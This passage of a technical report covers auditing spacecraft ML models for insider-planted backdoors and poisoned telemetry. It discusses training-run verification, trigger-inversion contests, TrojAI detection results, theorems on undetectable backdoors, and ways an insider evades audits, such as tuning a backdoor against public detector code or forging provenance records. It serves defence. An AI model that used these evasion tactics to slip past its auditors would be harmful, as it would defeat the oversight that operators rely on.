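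ECSS lets customers adapt its standards to each mission, so they do not need to wait for new law to require that two people approve changes to training data, labels, test sets and model releases. They can also require the supplier to hand over the provenance record with the model. Adding these terms before signing the contract is much easier than asking for the records after something has gone wrong.

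## What can an audit find, and what does it miss?

An auditor can examine the records of a model's training or the model itself. From the records, an auditor can detect weights that someone edited after training, but cannot confirm that a signed label was correct. Testing the model can reveal a backdoor that left no trace in the records, but only if the tests look for the behavior it causes.

### Checking fingerprints and sources

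The easiest way to check the records is to recompute the fingerprints of the data, code and model file, compare them with the provenance record, and look for gaps in the logs. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes an early version of this check. The developer fingerprints each part of the training record, including the order of the examples, combines the fingerprints step by step into one, and signs it. An auditor can later ask for one part of the record and check that it belongs to the signed record.

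A matching fingerprint shows that the auditor has the right file. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that it does not show how the file was produced. A developer who trains on altered data but records the fingerprint of the unaltered set will pass this check.

The auditor can also trace training examples to their sources. For a telemetry model, the auditor takes a training window, finds its readings in the cleaned archive, and reruns the cleaning software on the original downlink recording. A program can do this for every window. Labels take longer to check, because someone has to compare them with the anomaly report and the command log. Tracing stops at the earliest surviving copy, so if someone altered the readings before the ground station recorded them, all the later copies will agree.

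### Why a second training run rarely matches

An auditor can check whether the declared data produced the model by training it again on that data. Even without tampering, two runs usually start from different random weights, and *SciCheck* (2026) notes that they end at different but equally valid weights. Reusing the same random numbers and order of examples removes much of the difference, but not all of it.

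Some of what remains comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) list several other causes. Some hardware rounds once where other hardware rounds twice, some treats numbers very close to zero as zero, and different chips draw different random numbers from the same seed. Even a single chip can give different results if it schedules the work differently, according to *Hawkeye* (2026). Each training step builds on the one before, so tiny differences can grow into visibly different weights.

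### Checking a run in short stretches

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed checking parts of a training run instead of comparing only the final models. The developer regularly saves the weights as checkpoints and logs which examples the model saw between them. The auditor picks some of the stretches between checkpoints, retrains them, and checks that the resulting weights are close to the saved ones. Because each stretch is short, rounding differences have little time to grow.

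The method was meant to settle who had trained a disputed model and to catch hired workers who returned false updates. It guards against people who try to do less computing than real training requires. An insider who plants a backdoor by fine-tuning does all the computing, so they can produce a genuine proof. Other researchers also found ways to fake the original proofs.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, addressed the auditor's question more directly by asking which data had produced a model. One of their checks retrains a stretch from checkpoint W₀ to get a result R, then measures how far R is from the saved checkpoint W₁:

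error = |R − W₁| ÷ ½(|R − W₀| + |W₁ − W₀|)

If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. The auditor has to decide how much error to allow, since a strict limit rejects some honest runs and a loose one leaves room for small edits.

Choi and colleagues also developed a check that needs less computation. It relies on a model doing unusually well on examples it has just seen. If the declared examples show no such improvement at the checkpoint where it should appear, the developer probably did not use them. The checks added as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training. These experiments used language models, and the effect may be weaker for telemetry, because neighbouring training windows overlap and the model sees most readings many times.

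The developer must also commit to a random seed in advance. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could choose starting weights or an order of training examples that makes a false training record end at the desired model.

Choi and colleagues accept that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. Random sampling can also miss falsified training. An auditor who reruns 10 of 100 stretches of training, chosen at random, has a 10% chance of including the falsified one if there is only one, and a 67% chance of including at least one if there are ten. Many satellite models are small enough that an auditor could rerun all the training instead. The telemetry monitor that Alcarria and colleagues tested takes about 17 minutes to retrain.

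### Newer methods

Several methods from 2026 deal with the mismatch between honest runs. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the values the training software uses to correct the weights, and allows for normal differences between machines. *SciCheck* has the developer publish the dataset, design and settings before training. It then checks whether the run as a whole looks genuine and whether short stretches can be repeated.

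*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional reruns. The method also lets an auditor ask whether a run used or omitted a particular piece of data. An operator that discovered a week of poisoned telemetry could use the answers to find the affected models, even if the provenance record was incomplete.

Donaghy and colleagues removed the mismatch with software that adds numbers in a fixed order, rounds the same way on every supported machine, and calculates each random number from its position in the sequence. An auditor with an ordinary computer can repeat any step in the training of their language model and get the same result, down to the last bit. The fixed order makes the calculations slower, but size should not prevent a mission from using the same approach, since the language model has 1.6 billion weights, over 100 times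 as many as the competition's N-HiTS forecaster.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace reruns, but *OVIG* describes them as still requiring too much computation for routine training of large models. It also describes secure hardware as incomplete protection, because attackers may be able to bypass the hardware's isolation.

Even an exact rerun proves only that the declared data produced the model. The table shows how the three record checks would deal with four kinds of tampering.

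| What the insider did | Comparing fingerprints | Tracing data to its source | Rerunning the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited the weights after training | Finds it if the record predates the edit | Misses it | Finds it if the edit exceeds the allowed error |
| Trained on undeclared data | Misses it | Misses it | Usually finds it, unless only a few examples differ |
| Rewrote old telemetry and declared it as training data | Finds it if an earlier fingerprint exists | Finds it if the original recording survives | Misses it |
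| Entered a false label from an authorised account | Misses it | Finds it if someone checks the label against other evidence | Misses it |

### What 217 teams found in 45 models

When the records are missing or misleading, the auditor has to test the model. ESA's Trojan Horse Hunt competition is the closest public trial of this for spacecraft. It used 45 forecasting models, all but one of which contained triggers, and contestants had to reconstruct those triggers as lists of numbers.

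The error for one trigger was the average, over all 225 values (75 in each of three channels, with zeros in any unused channel), of

|true value − reconstructed value| ÷ range

with any result above 1 counted as 1. The range was the difference between the trigger's highest and lowest values, with zero included among them. Without the added zero, a constant trigger would have had a range of zero and the formula would have failed.

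Kotowski and colleagues ranked the teams by their average error on 30 of the models. The table also gives each method's running time for all 45 models.

| Answer | Average error | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Winner, AmbrosM | 0.044 | 13 hours 7 minutes |
| Second place, ESA Sports | 0.051 | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| Third place, Shotte | 0.057 | Not published |
| Popular public notebook | 0.098 | 7 hours 9 minutes |
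| Organisers' method | 0.150 | 42 minutes |
| All zeros | 0.173 | – |

An answer that contains no trigger has an error of only 0.173 because many of the true values are zero. For example, if the trigger is one cycle of a sine wave in one of the three channels, the wave's average distance from zero is about 32% of its range. The other two channels are empty, so an all-zero answer has an error of only 0.32 ÷ 3, or about 0.11. The scores are useful for ranking methods, but an error of 0.15 does not mean that a method found 85% of the trigger.

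Only about half of the teams beat the all-zero answer, and 34% beat the organisers' method, but the best reconstructions were convincing. The winner's closely matched most of the triggers, including a random-looking oscillation that nobody could have guessed. ESA Sports reconstructed that oscillation poorly, mainly because its method included a smoothing step that removed rapid changes. Shotte reconstructed several triggers more accurately than the winner but missed one completely.

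The winner's running time works out at about 17 minutes per model on two graphics processors, which an auditor could accept. But these models had only three channels and one trigger length. Searching thousands of channels and many possible lengths would take far longer, and Kotowski and colleagues do not expect the leading methods to scale well.

### The winner's fixed-point idea

The winning method started with 35 simple shapes, such as steps and waves, and tried small changes to the best one. It then used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the values to improve a score. The score was higher when a guess produced a strong response that closely resembled the guess. The last main step used only the two conditions that define the competition's backdoor, without a score.

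As before, X is clean telemetry, T the trigger, C the clean model and P the poisoned one:

P(X) ≈ C(X)

P(X + T) ≈ C(X) + T

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the clean model:

P(X + T) − P(X) ≈ T

The true trigger therefore roughly equals the difference between the poisoned model's forecasts with and without it. For any guess d, define

G(d) = P(X + d) − P(X)

Then G(T) ≈ T, so T is approximately a fixed point of G. The contestant adds a guess for T to clean telemetry, calculates G, and uses the result as the next guess.

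This works only if each round brings the guess closer to T. Suppose the true trigger has a peak of 1, the first guess has a peak of 0.5, and each round removes 60% of the error. The peak goes from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.92 and 0.97. If each round instead increased the error by 20%, the peak would go from 0.5 to 0.4 and then 0.28. The guess could end up at zero, which is also a fixed point because adding nothing to the telemetry leaves the forecast unchanged, so the method needs a good first guess. AmbrosM found the step very effective for some triggers but still needed gradient descent to get closer to the rest.

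The calculation also relies on the forecast copying the trigger. In an attack like BackTime, the trigger and the false forecast have different shapes, so G(T) would give the false forecast instead of T. An auditor might still notice an unusually strong response to some guess, but could not recover the trigger by repeating this step.

### What the contestants knew

Kotowski and colleagues modelled the task on a security check of a newly fine-tuned forecaster, but contestants had help that an auditor may lack. They knew that the models were supposed to be poisoned with one trigger each, how long the triggers were, and what kind of response to look for. They also had a trusted reference model, along with its training data and code. They could submit three answers a day and see their average error on 15 of the triggers.

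The winner's fixed-point step does not use the reference model, so a mission without one could still try it. The step does need clean telemetry, because if X already contains the trigger, the poisoned model responds to it in both forecasts and the difference between them no longer isolates T.

An auditor with a reference model could also compare its weights with those of the audited model. The organisers had expected some leading teams to do this, but none of the best published solutions did. Nobody knows whether the other teams ignored the idea or tried it and got poor results.

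An auditor who has to approve dozens of honest updates needs to know how often a method finds triggers that aren't there. The competition provides little evidence of this because only one model was clean. For that model, 170 teams correctly gave an all-zero answer, including teams that found few triggers in any model. ESA Sports set its answer to zero by hand when its search did not converge.

### The TrojAI programme

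TrojAI, a US government programme on hidden backdoors, has much more evidence on false alarms. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started the programme in 2020 and published the final report in January 2026. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. None of the tests covered time-series forecasting.

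The researchers settled on two main ways to detect backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when the auditor has many clean and poisoned examples to compare. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, as the contestants did. It takes more computation but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

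The table gives the best reported trigger-inversion results for six of the test rounds. The detection score is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Type of model | Round | Models in test set | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
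| Text sentiment classifier | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Object detector | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Android malware detector | November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Network-traffic detector | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language model | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

These scores are high, but a mission would face a very different mix of clean and poisoned models. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half the models are poisoned, nine out of ten alarms are correct. If only one in 1,000 is poisoned, the detector will raise about 100 false alarms for every poisoned model. Staff would probably stop taking its alarms seriously after a few months.

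Reese and colleagues report that false positives remained a problem throughout the programme. One cause was "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns by accident. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. A telemetry model could learn that a certain command sequence always comes before a temperature rise, and a search for triggers might flag that sequence. An engineer who knows the spacecraft would then have to decide whether it was an attack.

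Many detectors also overfitted to the models in their own round. Changes in training settings could disrupt them, and adapting them to another kind of data took a lot of work. An operator should therefore not expect a detector built for image models to work on telemetry. The operator could plant known backdoors in copies of its own forecaster, then measure how many a detector finds and how often it raises false alarms on clean copies. This would test the detector only against attacks the operator had thought of.

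Backdoors that work less reliably can be harder to find. For question-answering models, detectors' scores usually fell only slightly when the backdoors were weaker. For language models, four detectors had perfect scores on the original test, but the worst of them did about as well as guessing on a set of only 12 models with weaker backdoors. This still matters for spacecraft because the ESA competition discarded triggers that produced a weak response, while an insider may be satisfied with a backdoor that works half the time.

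### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Some backdoors would escape even a much better detector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that a model can be backdoored so that no test a computer could finish in a realistic time can tell it from a clean one.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that any classifier can have a backdoor such that auditors who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the clean version. This is the paper's broadest result, and its proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as operators already do when they sign software updates.

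For auditors who also have the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain simple kinds of model. It assumes that no computer can efficiently solve particular mathematical problems, which are closely related to those behind some newer forms of encryption. Most cryptographers accept this kind of assumption, but nobody has proved it.

The theorem rules out a general test that can certify any model as clean, so an operator should take "no backdoor found" to mean only that the tests used did not find one, and should keep protecting the training process. The theorem does not say that every backdoor is undetectable, and the competition's backdoors clearly were detectable. It also does not show that someone could hide a backdoor in N-HiTS from an auditor who has the weights.

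Training records can help auditors detect tampering that tests on the model miss. In the main result for auditors with full access, the dishonest trainer uses honest data and the normal training method but tampers with the random numbers. If someone independent supplied those numbers and the auditor checked the run, the trainer could not tamper this way.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

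An operator can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved in a 2024 paper that this is possible for some backdoors if the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple mathematical pattern. Reese and colleagues credit Goldwasser and colleagues with evidence that repairing models could be practical even when detection is imperfect.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is always a weighted sum of the inputs. Then for any r,

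f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

To evaluate an input x that might contain a trigger, the operator picks a random r and runs the model on x + r and on r. The randomness disguises the trigger, so the backdoor is unlikely to activate. If the model is correct on most inputs, subtracting the second output from the first gives the correct result for x, but the operator never learns whether x contained a trigger. Real telemetry rarely follows the linear rule this method requires, so the proof does not carry over directly to a satellite forecaster.

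Practical methods for removing a backdoor retrain the model. In one TrojAI method, Selective Amnesia, the operator trains a suspect classifier on clean examples with random labels until it no longer performs its normal task or responds to the backdoor trigger. The operator then retrains it on the normal task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need examples that the insider has not altered.

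Repairs can also damage a healthy model. In one TrojAI test on image classifiers, simply pruning weights left the clean models only 51% accurate. Reese and colleagues warn that no current method guarantees complete removal. A repaired telemetry model therefore needs the same acceptance tests as a new one.

### Who controls the evidence?

All these audits depend on something the auditor trusts, and an insider may control it. Suppose a developer replaces the reference model with a copy that has the same backdoor as the update. Comparing the two models will not reveal the backdoor. The auditor should keep a separate copy of the reference model and check its fingerprint against a record that the developer cannot change.

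An insider who controls the test set can remove the cases that the altered model gets wrong. TrojAI offers a good way to prevent this. NIST kept the test models secret and ran research teams' detection software on isolated machines without network access. A mission could similarly have the developer submit a model, which the auditor would test on telemetry the developer has never seen. The auditor should limit how often developers can resubmit and how much detail they get back, because developers could otherwise gradually learn what is in the test.

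The competition's winning detection code is public, so a developer can run it on a backdoored model at home and adjust the backdoor until the code finds nothing. Auditors should still use public methods, but adding a few private checks would make this tactic less reliable.

An insider who controls the logs is an even more serious threat. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* describes an attacker who compromises the system that certifies training runs and uses it to give a poisoned run a valid provenance record. Keeping the logs with another team helps. It also helps to choose which stretches of training to rerun only after the developer has handed over the checkpoints, because an attacker who knew the choice in advance could leave those stretches clean.

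An audit is harder to keep independent when it needs specialist knowledge. An auditor who finds a strange pattern may ask a flight-control engineer whether it is a normal manoeuvre, and that engineer may have planted it. The auditor should ask for the command log as well as an opinion, or ask a second engineer who did not label the data.

An auditor with full access to the weights, archive and logs also becomes a possible insider. Choi and colleagues assume that the auditor will keep this material secure, and they leave confidential checks to later work. A mission can reduce the risk by letting the auditor run checks on the mission's servers without taking copies away, provided the people under audit do not administer those servers.

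Shigol and colleagues recommend reassessing the risks every year and after any major change to software or retraining. That is reasonable for a full review, but a monitor that is retrained daily would produce hundreds of models between annual reviews. Fingerprint checks and reruns can be automated for every release, with the slower search for triggers reserved for major updates and a random sample of the rest. The auditor should choose that sample, because a developer who knows which releases will get only the quick checks can wait to tamper with one of those.

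## What limits the damage when a tampered model is in use?

An audit can miss a backdoor, so a mission also needs to limit what a tampered model can do in use. The simplest way is to keep the model from controlling anything directly. Fixed rules, comparisons with other results and spacecraft monitoring add protection, and good backups shorten recovery.

### Advice and fixed rules

Learned telemetry monitors only advise operators, so a controller can check the readings before acting on a false alarm from a tampered monitor. If the monitor stays silent during a fault, the older limit checks still raise an alarm once a value leaves its range, and the mission loses only the early warning. This protection weakens if controllers trust the monitor enough to stop checking the telemetry themselves.

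Models that act without a person's approval need a fallback. Shigol and colleagues recommend software that switches to fixed rules in abnormal conditions, especially for essential functions such as power management. Suppose a model sets a battery's charging current. The flight software accepts any value from 2 to 6 amps, and uses a fixed 4 amps if the model's output is outside that range or the battery gets too hot. A tampered model could still set the current to 6 amps every time and slowly wear out the battery. A narrower range would reduce the possible damage, but also the benefit of using a model.

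The fallback has to work independently of the model. In this example, the rule should read the battery's temperature sensor directly, and the model's developer should not be able to change the rule's limits.

Attackers can also exploit a fallback, so SPARTA's countermeasure CM0042, *Robust Fault Management*, requires designers to check whether an attacker could benefit from deliberately triggering each protective response. The Aerospace Corporation's *SV-AV-5* describes spacecraft that accept a wider range of commands in safe mode or check commands less strictly. A false forecast that leads controllers to order safe mode could therefore help a second attack, as well as cause the repeated interruptions described earlier. It would be sensible to require a confirming sensor reading before anyone orders safe mode because of a forecast.

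### Comparing results from orbit and the ground

Shigol and colleagues also suggest comparing the results of a model on board with those of a copy on the ground. *In-orbit demonstration of a re-trainable machine learning payload for processing optical imagery* (Mateo-Garcia, Veitch-Michaelis and colleagues, 2023) shows how closely two untampered copies can agree. The team ran a flood-mapping model on a D-Orbit satellite and on similar hardware on the ground, using the same Sentinel-2 image, and the two water maps were more than 99.99% alike. The satellite already had the image in storage, so it only had to send down the map, which was almost 4,900 times smaller than the image. An operator could repeat such a test often without using much radio time.

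A mismatch could mean that someone altered the onboard model or its results in transit, or that radiation damaged the memory. The image had about 120 million pixels, so even a 0.01% disagreement could cover 12,000 of them, or 1.2 square kilometres. An altered ship detector could hide many ships in that area. The operator should therefore check where the maps differ as well as how much.

This comparison misses a backdoor that was in the model before upload, because both copies have it. To find one, the operator needs a second method that the same insider could not have altered. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues also tested a formula that finds water by comparing green and infrared light, and a formula has no training data to poison. The formula's maps were noisier than those of the neural networks, so it would be most useful for spotting large errors.

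### Watching the spacecraft's behaviour

SPARTA's CM0032, *On-board Intrusion Detection & Prevention*, describes onboard software that looks for known attack patterns and unusual behaviour. The software keeps records for investigators and can respond automatically or wait for instructions from the ground. Automatic responses must be compatible with fault management so that they do not endanger the spacecraft. Such software might detect the program running a model sending commands it has never sent before, but it would probably miss a false forecast, because the program would still be doing its usual job.

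Many current spacecraft lack onboard intrusion detection. SPARTA links 62 security controls to it, and a US baseline for national-security systems already includes 47 of them (Bailey, 2025, *SPARTA Countermeasure Utilization & Prioritization*). Bailey attributes the gap mainly to poor interpretation of the controls and a lack of awareness of the threat. He adds that encryption and authentication guard the entry points but do not stop insiders.

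According to The Aerospace Corporation's *Space Threat and Risk Detection and Reporting* (2024), the Detection and Reporting System (DARS) uses fixed rules, statistical models and learned models to search a spacecraft's telemetry for signs of cyber intrusions, radio interference and lasers aimed at the satellite. Its developers demonstrated it on the US weather satellites NOAA-20 and NOAA-21. Neff's *Detection and Reporting* (2020) describes the preparations for NOAA-21, which involved about 80,000 telemetry measurements and 28 gigabytes of data a day.

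One aim was to find problems while readings were still within their limits. That could help when a tampered model's outputs stay inside the permitted range. In the battery example, a system like DARS might notice that the battery was charging at a higher current than usual, even though 6 amps was allowed.

Unusual behaviour would still need an explanation. *A Detection and Reporting System for Spacecraft Hazards*, by Perlongo, Green and colleagues, describes work to connect DARS to an expert system that recognises the effects of charged particles in space. The Aerospace Corporation's *Aerospace's SPARTEND Integrates Space-Cyber Threat Knowledge with Autonomous Detection* describes another tool, SPARTEND, which matches unusual telemetry to attack behaviour in SPARTA. Neither source gives rates of missed attacks or false alarms, so it is hard to judge how much protection the tools offer. ExecutiveGov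 reported in July 2026 that open-source threat detectors based on SPARTA would follow within months, which may give other missions a free alternative.

### Monitors that learn from telemetry

A monitor that learns from telemetry can itself be poisoned. DARS adapts as a spacecraft ages and uses operators' feedback to reduce false alarms, so an insider could try to teach it that signs of an attack are normal. Its fixed rules don't have this weakness, and engineers can add rules without retraining.

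At DLR, someone must verify each relabelled alert before ATHMoS retrains on it, according to Helmsauer and colleagues. A false label that passed this check would reach the short-term model the following night and the long-term model the next weekend. One false label might have little effect, because ATHMoS needs enough similar examples before it classifies a behaviour as normal. However, DLR was developing software to suppress alerts that closely resemble relabelled ones. That would reduce false alarms from rare events, but an insider might then need fewer false labels.

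Some monitors resist poisoning much better than others. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detectors on data from a water-treatment testbed. The most damaging tests added attack readings to the supposedly normal training data, in amounts from 1% to 10% of its original size. The table gives F1 scores for six of the detectors.

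| Detector | What it compares new data with | Score with clean training data | Lowest score after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Sequences a neural network can reproduce | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | How crowded the nearby training data is | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Nearest neighbours | The closest training examples | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | The outline of normal data | 0.81 | 0.75 |
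| Principal component analysis | The main patterns of variation | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate a reading | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The LSTM autoencoder was the best detector when trained on clean data, but adding 1% attack readings to that data halved its score. Methods that rely on nearby examples did worst, probably because each attack reading in the training data gives similar attacks a close neighbour.

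ATHMoS also compares new data with its nearest neighbours, but it first removes obvious outliers and earlier high-priority anomalies, which may protect it. Helmsauer and colleagues describe SESAM, CNES's experimental monitor, as combining a one-class support vector machine, one of the steadier types, with a clustering method that was not among the 11 detectors tested. The combination may therefore respond differently. The test results come from a single water-treatment dataset. Ozbek and colleagues also set the alarm thresholds using clean, labelled data, so an insider who could alter that data too might do more damage.

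A mission could run one of the steadier detectors alongside its most accurate one. It could also keep an old monitor that it never retrains. New poisoned data can't affect that monitor, but the monitor will raise more false alarms as the spacecraft ages.

### Cyber-safe mode

If a tampered model threatens the spacecraft itself, the operator may need cyber-safe mode (SPARTA countermeasure CM0044), in which the spacecraft shuts down nonessential functions and runs only trusted software and settings. Unlike ordinary safe mode, which is meant for faults, cyber-safe mode is meant for attacks, so it keeps authentication and encryption on.

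The Aerospace Corporation's *Complete compromise or corruption of running state* requires a "gold" image for cyber-safe mode, a master copy whose source and integrity the spacecraft can verify. Hardware protection should prevent anyone from modifying it. If possible, the image should contain fixed rules instead of a learned model, because a backdoor planted in the model before launch would return with every recovery. A monitor that runs only on the ground doesn't need cyber-safe mode, since controllers can switch the monitor off.

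### Recovery step by step

An operator that suspects tampering could recover in this order:

1. Stop using the model and rely on fixed rules. Pause automatic retraining too, because a daily run could produce another tampered model that night.
2. Preserve evidence before replacing anything. Copy the model, training data, labels and logs, and record their fingerprints. Someone outside the model's team should keep the copies.
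3. Use the provenance records to find every model trained on the suspect data.
4. Restore a version from before the tampering, after checking its fingerprint.
5. Retrain on data that engineers have checked against the original recordings and other evidence. Put the new model through the usual release tests, then run it alongside the restored one before relying on it.

The third step can turn up more models than expected. Li (2022) describes a satellite-monitoring system in which each training session starts from the previous session's results. *A Machine Learning System in GOES-R Ground System* describes a monitor built for US weather satellites that works the same way. This makes retraining faster, but a model trained this month on clean data may still carry traces of tampering from two years ago. The search should also include models that learned from data the tampered monitor had selected.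 If the monitor failed to flag a fault, readings from that fault may have entered their training data as normal.

Even a careful search may miss some of what the tampering changed, according to SPARTA. If engineers can't tell which readings from a suspect period are genuine, it is safer to leave them all out.

### Why the oldest backup may be the only safe one

An operator that discovers tampering may not know when it began. Suppose an engineer who has had access to the archive for two years is caught changing last month's data. If the older logs no longer exist, the only backups known to be safe from that engineer are those made before the engineer had access.

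An old model may no longer match the spacecraft's behaviour. In an invented example, a healthy temperature rises by 0.1 degrees a month as the spacecraft ages. Its readings have a standard deviation of 1 degree, and each model raises an alarm at 3 degrees above the average at the time of its training.

| Age of the restored model | Distance from today's average to the alarm | Healthy readings that set off the alarm |
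|---|---|---|
| New | 3.0 degrees | 0.13% |
| 6 months | 2.4 degrees | 0.8% |
| 12 months | 1.8 degrees | 3.6% |
| 24 months | 0.6 degrees | 27% |

With one reading every ten minutes, a new model would raise about one false alarm every five days, and the two-year-old model about 40 a day. If the temperature had fallen instead, the old model's alarm threshold would be 5.4 degrees above today's average, and it would miss real faults. The operator could reset the threshold using telemetry received after the engineer lost access, which would make the old model usable while a new one is trained.

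Under SPARTA's CM0056, *Data Backup*, at least one backup copy must be out of reach of the accounts that manage the working systems. The operator also has to keep some backups for years, because tampering can go unnoticed for that long. DLR plans to run a new version of ATHMoS beside the old one and keep the old one as a backup after the switch. DLR could then quickly undo a bad update, but both versions could have learned from the same poisoned archive.

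### How long it takes to replace a model in orbit

A replacement for an onboard model also has to fit through the uplink. Take a model the size of the competition's forecaster, with 12.7 million weights stored at 32 bits each:

12.7 million × 32 = 406 million bits

406 million ÷ 64,000 bits per second = 6,350 seconds, or about 106 minutes

If each pass over a ground station lasts ten minutes, the upload needs eleven passes. Storing the weights at 8 bits each reduces the upload to about 26 minutes, or three passes. These figures leave out error correction, repeated transmissions and the ordinary commands that share the link.

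The assumed rate is realistic for a large mission. eoPortal lists a command uplink of 64 kilobits per second for Sentinel-2. The mission's commands go mainly through one station, in Kiruna, Sweden, according to ESA's *Data flow*. At one pass per 100-minute orbit, eleven passes would take about 17 hours.

Many missions have slower links. *A Tutorial on the Tracking, Telemetry, and Command (TT&C) for Space Missions* (Modenini and Ripani) gives typical command rates of a few kilobits per second or less. At 4 kilobits per second, the 32-bit model would need 170 passes and the 8-bit version would need 43.

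Downloading a suspect model as evidence can be much faster. Sentinel-2's telemetry link runs at 2 megabits per second, so a 32-bit copy of a model this size would take less than four minutes. Operators usually have little reason to overwrite a suspect model without saving it first.

Smaller models make recovery easier. On the D-Orbit satellite, uploads had to be under 500 kilobytes, so Mateo-Garcia and colleagues chose a network with 260,000 weights. They retrained it on the ground using four pictures from the satellite's camera, then replaced the weights in orbit. A 500-kilobyte file would take about a minute to upload at Sentinel-2's uplink rate.

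An older version of The Aerospace Corporation's *SV-MA-5* includes a sample requirement to return from cyber-safe mode to mission operations within 20 minutes. Uploading either version of the 12.7-million-weight model at 64 kilobits per second would take longer than that, so the mission would have to resume with fixed rules or an earlier model stored on board. Controllers could switch to a stored model with a short command, but it would need the same protection from changes as the gold image, and would be safe only if it predated the tampering.
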